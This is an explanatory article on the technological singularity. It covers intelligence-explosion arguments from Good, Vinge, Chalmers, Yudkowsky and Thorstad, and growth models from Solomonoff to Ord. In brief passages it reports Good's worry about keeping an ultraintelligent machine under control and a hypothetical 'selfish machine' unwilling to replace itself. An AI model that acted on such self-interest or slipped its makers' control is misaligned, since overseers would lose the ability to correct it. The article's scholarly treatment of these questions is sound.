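# The technological singularity: the intelligence explosion, the dates set for it, and the rules that might not outlast it

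## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. In most accounts that intelligence belongs to machines, although some writers also include people whose minds technology has enhanced. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and AI researchers have used the term in different senses. Some mean a runaway process in which machines design better machines, some mean an event that will happen by a stated date, and others mean a point after which nothing people have learned so far would help them predict events. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may lend little support to another.

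### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a long memoir of his friend von Neumann, who had created the theory of games and done early work on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading toward an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This account is a single sentence in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and gives no date or mechanism. It does not mention intelligent machines, though von Neumann had begun a theory of automata before he died. The previous sentence is about von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science.

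In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations they rely on break down. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, drew on both senses. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. Vinge writes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first printed piece on the idea was a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The column was partly a complaint that any writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

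Most later writers start from a statement Vinge made ten years afterwards at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's report but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he listed four ways it might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might join themselves closely enough to computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. If none of these happened, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

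If human engineers, working faster and faster, delivered cheap fusion power, a cure for ageing and cities on Mars within one decade, human affairs as we know them might well not continue. That would satisfy von Neumann's description of a singularity but not Vinge's, because people would still be doing the inventing. A machine that could out-think every living scientist would meet Vinge's definition from its first day, even if it had not yet changed anything.

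### Three claims under one name

Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three claims within a few paragraphs. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw no reason why the new intelligences should not create still more intelligent ones, "on a still-shorter time scale". He also held that existing models must be discarded at that point. Readers who meet the claims together tend to accept or reject them together, but it is quite easy to accept one without the others.

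The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this hardly affects his argument, which was about what the machine would do if it existed.

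A predicted date for machines overtaking humans can also prove right without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a "linear takeover", in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount every year. Suppose machines were at 40 per cent of the human level in 2016 and gained five points a year. They would draw level in 2028 and be ahead in 2029, inside Vinge's window, without any acceleration. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. A machine that improves steadily can therefore seem stuck for years and then seem to leap.

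The claim that the outcome is unpredictable is also separate from the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. A chain reaction in uranium is explosive, but physicists can calculate its course in advance. Conversely, a superhuman machine that never improved itself might still make choices that nobody could foresee. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the questions apart. He stood by his window of 2005 to 2030, then asked whether anyone now knew more about what the world would be like afterwards, and answered "no".

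Vinge (2005) used the word "singularity" for both slow and fast transitions. In a "soft takeoff", the transition takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence ends in 2030. People often confuse this date with those of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

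### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools of thought in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that technological change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict with fair precision when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong version is that nobody could know what such a mind would do without being at least as clever, so the future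 beyond it is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before physical limits stop it.

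Event Horizon matches the unpredictability claim above, and Intelligence Explosion matches the explosion claim. Accelerating Change matches the date claim less closely, because only its strong version yields dates, and someone could consistently believe that technology accelerates without naming a year. People also don't always keep to one school, since Vinge offered a range of dates as well.

Yudkowsky also observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Anyone who believes in the explosion should expect the pace to change once machines do the work, and anyone who believes in the event horizon should say that no person can predict that part of the curve. This seems right, but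 the conflict concerns only forecasts that run past the arrival. A forecast of the arrival itself is compatible with both of the other strong claims, which is why Vinge could give a range of dates for it and call what follows unknowable without contradicting himself.

Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term, and found that the main ones fall into much the same three groups. One of the others is an "inflexion point", when progress is fastest, before it slows down. This is nearly the reverse of what most people understand by the word. Another is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find this plausible. But the word "singularity" has encouraged critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Looking at how quantities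 grow shows why this is a mistake.

### Four kinds of growth

The table follows four quantities, each of which starts at 2.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 2 every year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | Doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential, but not singular | Squares itself every year | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | about 4.3 billion |
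| Singular | 10 divided by the number of years left until year 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage, such as 100 per cent for a quantity that doubles annually. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises over time. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year grows by 100 per cent in the first year, 300 per cent in the second and 1,500 per cent in the third. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it still has a finite value at every date.

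Singular growth is also super-exponential, but it passes every finite level before a fixed date. In the table, it takes four years to catch up with the linear quantity. It reaches 100 when a tenth of a year remains before year 5 and 1,000 when a hundredth remains, and it overtakes the squaring quantity within the last tenth of a second. On a graph, the curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a vertical line that it never touches, called a vertical asymptote.

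The two faster kinds are easy to confuse, partly because of a common assumption in economic modelling. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this assumption, which is that a quantity A grows at a rate of kA^r, where k and r are constants. Growth is then linear if r is 0, exponential if r is 1, and singular if r is above 1, so anything faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Other growth rates don't all have this property. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to A log A, like the squaring quantity in the table, outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite.

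### What the asymptote means

The last cell of the table has no value because the rule would require dividing by zero. This does not mean that something in the world becomes infinite. A model always leaves things out, and an effect that is too small to notice at the start may dominate later. Ord gives the example of an animal population that grows exponentially. With a small term added for overcrowding, the curve looks the same for a long time before it levels off. Singular growth could reach a limit in the same way, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models expects the real quantity to reach infinity. Kurzweil did not expect it to, and Ord reports that he found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Vinge, too, told his audience in 2005 that nothing need become infinite at a singularity.

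Johansen and Sornette (2001), for example, fitted several curves to historical world population data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. One of them, fitted to the years 0 to 1998, reached an infinite number of people around 2078, which they called "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They therefore treat the asymptote as the sign of a coming change of regime. The real population had already begun to leave the singular path long before, as its growth rate peaked in 1970 at 2.1 per cent a year. Their reading is reasonable but limited. If a singular curve has fitted well so far, its asymptote sets the latest date by which some omitted factor must take over, but the curve cannot show whether a plateau, a slowdown or a collapse will follow.

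Such models may still be useful. Nothing can grow to infinity, so a singular curve must fail somewhere, but that doesn't show that it fails early enough to matter. It might describe AI progress for only a few years and still, as Ord points out, cover a very large range of capability before it failed.

### Fitted and structural rules

The unpredictability claim raises a different difficulty, because it concerns rules in general and not one curve. Vinge wrote in 1993 of throwing away "all the previous rules". How plausible that is depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

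A fitted rule is a pattern found in past data, with no guarantee that its causes will persist. For example, a regular customer at a supermarket may notice that the wait at six in the evening is about eight minutes. This rule is useful, but it fails once the shop opens two more tills or a new housing estate fills up nearby.

A structural rule follows from constraints or incentives, and holds for as long as they do. In the same supermarket, the queues at the tills are usually about the same length, because shoppers can see all of them and prefer the shortest. If the number of customers doubled, the eight-minute rule would fail, but the queues would still be about equal. That would change only if something interfered with the causes, such as a partition that hid half the tills from view.

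The population curve that ends in 2078 is a fitted rule. Sandberg gives a structural one. If nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space that anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Growth that needs ever more material resources therefore cannot stay exponential forever, whether people or machines are doing the growing.

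## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion (1965)

Good (1965) made the argument for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper about the brain. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the human brain, human thought or both, so he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells store meanings. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess at the principles behind later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them all.

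In a famous paragraph, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design "even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition and the premise about design are both hard to dispute. Anyone who doubts that designing machines is an intellectual activity can add it to the definition. The step to "even better machines" needs a little more explanation. A machine that designs better than any person can presumably produce something better than any person could, so if a person designed the machine, it can produce something better than itself. But no single person designs a modern computer, and a machine might outdo every individual engineer while achieving less than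 the few thousand engineers who together built it. The definition does not cover this case, although one could fix this by comparing the machine with whole organisations, or by supposing that its owners run many copies. The step to an explosion is much less secure, because Good does not say in the paragraph how much better each machine will be than the last.

According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the paragraph almost always leave out two of Good's ideas. One is the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The other is a condition at the end of the paragraph, where Good says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

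An explosion doesn't require the machine to be docile, since a machine that ignored its makers could still design a better one. But the benefit to people does depend on docility, because they could stop inventing only if the machine invented on their behalf. Together, the two omitted statements imply that people need the machine soon in order to survive, but must rely on it to explain how they can control it.

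### The versions of 1959 and 1962

Good had already made this argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His worry about control therefore predates the famous paragraph, though by 1965 he was relying on the machine's willingness to explain itself rather than on the aims its designers would choose.

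In a 1962 chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good gave his fullest account of how people might build an ultraintelligent machine. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only about a million of them on human forms. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then be possible at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

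At that stage, he wrote, there would unquestionably be "an explosive development in science". In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a much weaker claim than predicting a runaway in machine intelligence. One or two generations of very able machines, working on medicine and physics, could speed up science that much even if they never produced a successor much better than themselves.

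The chapter also includes reservations that are not in the 1965 paragraph. Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In another note he considered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, but he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. One of the book's associate editors added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take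 a very long time over them.

### How much better each machine has to be

Suppose people build a machine and give its ability a score of 100. It designs a successor that scores 110, which designs another, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as the argument requires. The table shows four ways the scores could continue.

| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 10 | Generations needed to reach 200 |
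|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 118.8 | just under 120 | never |
| 10, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on | 110 | 115 | 118.3 | 120.8 | 129.3 | 12,367 |
| Always 10 points | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 200 | 10 |
| Always 10 per cent | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 259.4 | 8 |

If each gain is half the last, the gains add up to at most 20 points, so the score approaches 120 but never passes it. Every machine in this line can design a better one, yet there is no explosion. If each gain is instead 10 per cent of the current score, the score doubles within eight generations and eventually passes any given level.

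The gains in the second row also get smaller each time, but their sum has no limit. Ord uses gains of this shape to show that shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. Even so, the score takes more than twelve thousand generations to double, so the absence of a ceiling is not enough for an explosion. An explosion also depends on how quickly the generations follow one another, which the table leaves out and the mathematical models of the loop treat as a separate quantity.

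### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the argument's missing premise explicit. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades, so his claim is much weaker than those of most people who write about an explosion.

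He expected AI to arrive because the brain appears to be a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Whether people can then get from AI to AI+ depends on the method they use to create AI. Sexual reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. But people can nearly always improve computer programs and learning algorithms a little, which is enough to get from AI to AI+.

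The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers supports it with the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. If this is true, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, as in the bottom row of the table. The argument does not require the thesis to hold for every kind of machine or indefinitely. If a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence, forty-nine successive increases of 10 per cent are enough.

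Chalmers admits that the plausibility of the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. A measure that supports the argument will almost always have a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, that does not. He therefore asks only for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent. He also shows that the argument can use programming ability instead of intelligence, provided that better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. The explosion would then be in programming ability. The capacity to do science or make peace would explode with it only so far as these are connected with programming, and Chalmers leaves open how far they are.

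Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a law against AI research, and an AI+ that sees no advantage in creating its own replacement, much like the selfish machine of 1962. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or active prevention. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because if they set in early, the systems lack the capacity itself and the proportionality thesis is false.

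Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. He observed that Turing's design ability was relatively close to an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises two convincing objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The second is that it conflates intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers.

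Two years after his article, Chalmers answered twenty-six commentaries on it in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may reach a limit, as the top row of the table does. Chalmers replied that his definitions already exclude such a series, because they count a machine as the next in line only if it improves on its maker by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but one can still doubt that there will always be a next machine in that sense. Chalmers more or less agreed. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and thought that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it.

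In his reply, Chalmers also parodies Good's argument, building on a remark by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley that what goes for designing machines may also go for teaching people. He defines a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would accept it. A teacher who is 10 per cent better probably can't make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit their progress. Machine design may well be different, but showing this takes facts about machine design, not just a definition.

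### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the size of the gains as a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better. He asked how large the returns are when the AI keeps reinvesting them in the same way.

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor gives rise to an average of k further neutrons, so the number of neutrons shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew so slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If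 the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance and could pull out the control rod gradually, but Yudkowsky says nobody understands thinking machines nearly as well.

The rows of the table differ only in k, which is 0.5 when each gain is half the last, exactly 1 when every gain is 10 points, and 1.1 when every gain is 10 per cent. If k is constant and below 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by 1 − k. A first gain of 10 points therefore leads to a total gain of 20 points if k is 0.5, 100 if it is 0.9, and 1,000 if it is 0.99. In the last case the machine goes from 100 to 1,100 although the process never sustains itself. So machines could far exceed human intelligence without an explosion if k were close enough to 1.

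Yudkowsky sketched three positions. On the "fizzle" view, k is below 1, because most known problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each further gain in performance. People might then build a machine as able as von Neumann and find that it does less interesting work than he did, since he and others have already made the easier discoveries. On the "combustion" view, k is only slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it grows roughly exponentially. Machines would join it gradually, and no single machine would matter much.

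Yudkowsky favours the "explosion" view, in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, because an AI can rewrite its software or move to more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Part of his evidence is that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so improving a brain does not seem to have become exponentially harder. He adds that economic history understates what an AI could do, because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains.

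These arguments seem mainly to show how indirect the evidence is. The economy is a poor guide to minds that can redesign themselves, for the reason Yudkowsky gives. But natural selection does not work the way engineers do, and the spacing of a few fossil species is a rough measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky calls his own short version of the point "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that historical facts could rule out some of the curves.

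### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes the assumption about growth. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this improbable to begin with, so he thinks its supporters need very strong evidence. He does not dispute that machines may reach human-level intelligence, and he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea.

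The hypothesis he describes is a strong one. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he notes that most authors have faster growth in mind, often towards a vertical asymptote. Ord's recent work gives him some support, finding that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But much weaker growth would fit what Good meant by "explosive" in 1962, and a thousandfold increase over twenty years would surely be worrying. *Rebooting the singularity*, written in answer to such criticisms, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is far easier to defend and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying.

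#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. His main evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising steeply across a range of industries, products and firms while its productivity fell. In their best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially because the industry kept adding people. Thorstad cites a similar pattern in medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

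This evidence seriously weakens one argument for an explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the rate at which a system's intelligence grows to be the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He got an explosion by assuming that the difficulty falls as the system improves. To support this, he assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. As Thorstad says, the effort was far from constant.

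The growing difficulty of finding new ideas does less damage to Good's argument, because there the researchers are themselves a product of the research. For chips to go on doubling at the usual pace, research effort had to grow eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, the period Thorstad gives, or about 7 per cent a year. An industry that hires people cannot keep this up for ever, but machines that design machines might, if each generation adds more to the research effort than the next one needs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* makes this one of its conditions for an explosion, requiring AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to discover. Thorstad replies that ideas become harder to find whoever is looking for them. He is right, but the number of discoveries also depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are.

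He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. Changing the bottom row of the table shows how large. If the gain starts at 10 per cent and that percentage halves in every generation, the score levels off at about 121. If the percentage shrinks by a twentieth each time, the score levels off at about seven times its starting value, and if it shrinks by a fiftieth, at about 130 times. All three cases have diminishing returns and a ceiling, but only the last would reach the hundredfold increase that Chalmers gave as an example of superintelligence. The dispute is therefore about how fast returns diminish, since hardly anyone denies that they do. The history of chips cannot settle that rate for AI research.

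#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improvement to be limited in the same way. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

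Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. Unlike a pile of uranium, an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is holding it up. It might replace the slow tenth of the algorithm with a different method, or concentrate on software while the factories catch up. Whether concentrating on software would be enough depends on how AI research uses computing power, since researchers need a great deal of it to test their ideas. If thought and computing power are complements, in economists' terms, more of one is worth little without more of the other. If they are good substitutes, cleverer researchers can get more out of the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as the main disagreement between sceptics of a software-only explosion and believers in one.

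In many of these cases, bottlenecks seem only to cap the speed of progress, and the cap may be high. Research that went ten times faster would fit a decade's work into a year. That would easily be faster than any science has moved before, though it would disappoint anyone who expected the speed to grow without limit.

Thorstad's argument from physical limits is similar. Chip makers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Any other route to better AI will also run into limits. Chalmers accepts this but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the best that physics permits. Both points are sound and compatible, since the limits on AI could lie well above human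 intelligence.

#### Slow returns on computing power

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in all five, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If this holds in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

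Whether performance grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players measure their strength in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds exponentially. Because of this rescaling problem, which Chalmers raised, Thorstad cannot show from Elo ratings that returns are poor, and his opponents cannot show from the odds that they are good. Thorstad has challenged them to name a measure that does grow exponentially and to explain why it matters. Good's argument depends on how much a machine contributes to designing the next one, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

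*Rebooting the singularity* addresses part of the challenge. It defends the weak version of the hypothesis, but also presents evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible and a mathematical model of the conditions under which such growth should occur. Evidence from machine learning at least concerns the right process, unlike the history of drugs, crops and chips. The most direct test would be to measure how much today's AI systems speed up work on their successors, as the AI companies tried to do in 2025 and 2026.

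## When a self-improving process would reach infinity: models from Solomonoff (1985) to Ord (2026)

Good's chain of machines has no dates, and adding them requires knowing how long each machine takes to design the next. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked this out for AI systems that do computer science and so speed up the computers they run on.

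Ord gives a simplified version of the model, in which AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers and the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, by which point the computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

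This depends on doubling times shrinking to a day, then a second, and eventually below any fixed length of time. The table shows what happens if every doubling must take at least three months.

| Speed compared with the start | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 4 times | 36 | 36 |
| 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 16 times | 45 | 45 |
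| 32 times | 46.5 | 48 |
| 64 times | 47.3 | 51 |
| 128 times | 47.6 | 54 |
| 256 times | 47.8 | 57 |
| 512 times | 47.9 | 60 |
| Every finite level | before 48 | never |

The minimum makes no difference for the first 45 months. At month 48, when the original process would reach infinity, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and at month 60 they are 512 times as fast. Their speed no longer reaches infinity, but it still grows sixteenfold every year. If that growth continued, the computers would be more than 500 million times their starting speed after ten years.

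### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Solomonoff's own model also included human researchers and money. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years when only people did the research, and that this rate would rise in proportion to the size of the research community of people and machines. The community grew as fast as a fixed annual budget could buy machines.

In this model any budget above zero leads to infinity, and a smaller budget only delays it. If a year's spending at the initial price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent delays infinity by only about 17 years because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

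Solomonoff did not expect the process to reach infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point in his own was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. The price had kept falling only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He called infinity "a bit high", but thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

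In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) started from a different assumption, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. In a third version, where people and computers both contribute, growth is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law for a long time, but once the computers' share becomes large, speed again reaches infinity at a finite date. A long record of steady exponential growth would therefore not be evidence against a later singularity of this kind.

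Moravec called his assumption "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. When he weakened it, the model still reached a singularity even if speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not if speed was merely proportional to knowledge. He could not solve the cases in between until four years later.

### The power-law equation

Most recent models use the equation introduced earlier, in which capability A improves at a rate of kA^r. The exponent r is what economists call an elasticity. If capability rises by 1 per cent, the rate of improvement rises by about r per cent. There are three regimes:

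- If r is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability need not stop growing. If r is ½, for example, it grows roughly as the square of time.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the times have a finite sum and growth is singular.

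Ord's version of Solomonoff's model is the case r = 2, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last, but capability still reaches infinity eventually. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found a simple formula for the date. If capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that, if it stayed constant, would multiply it by 2.72 in a year, it reaches infinity after 1/(r − 1) years. That is one year if r is 2, ten years if r is 1.1 and a hundred years if r is 1.01.

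The difference between r = 1 and r = 1.1 is small at first. After one year, capability is 2.72 in the exponential case (r = 1) and 2.87 in the singular one (r = 1.1). After five years the figures are 148 and 1,024, and after nine years they are about 8,100 and 10 billion.

Sandberg notes that economists' published growth models tend to exclude exponents above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that this reasoning assumes an abstract model must hold for ever. His objection seems right, but it only allows models to use exponents above 1. To find out whether AI research has such an exponent, we need to know what the exponent consists of.

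### Deriving the exponent from research by people

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each one's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplication. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make only 1.68 times as much progress, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half as much percentage growth once technology has improved fourfold. With a fixed number of people, growth in this model is always slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to exponential population growth.

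The result changes if AI systems as good as human researchers do the research, because the amount of labour then depends on A, the efficiency of their software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by A. Ord replaces L with CA and holds C constant, which brings in an extra factor of A^λ. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so r is 1 + λ − β.

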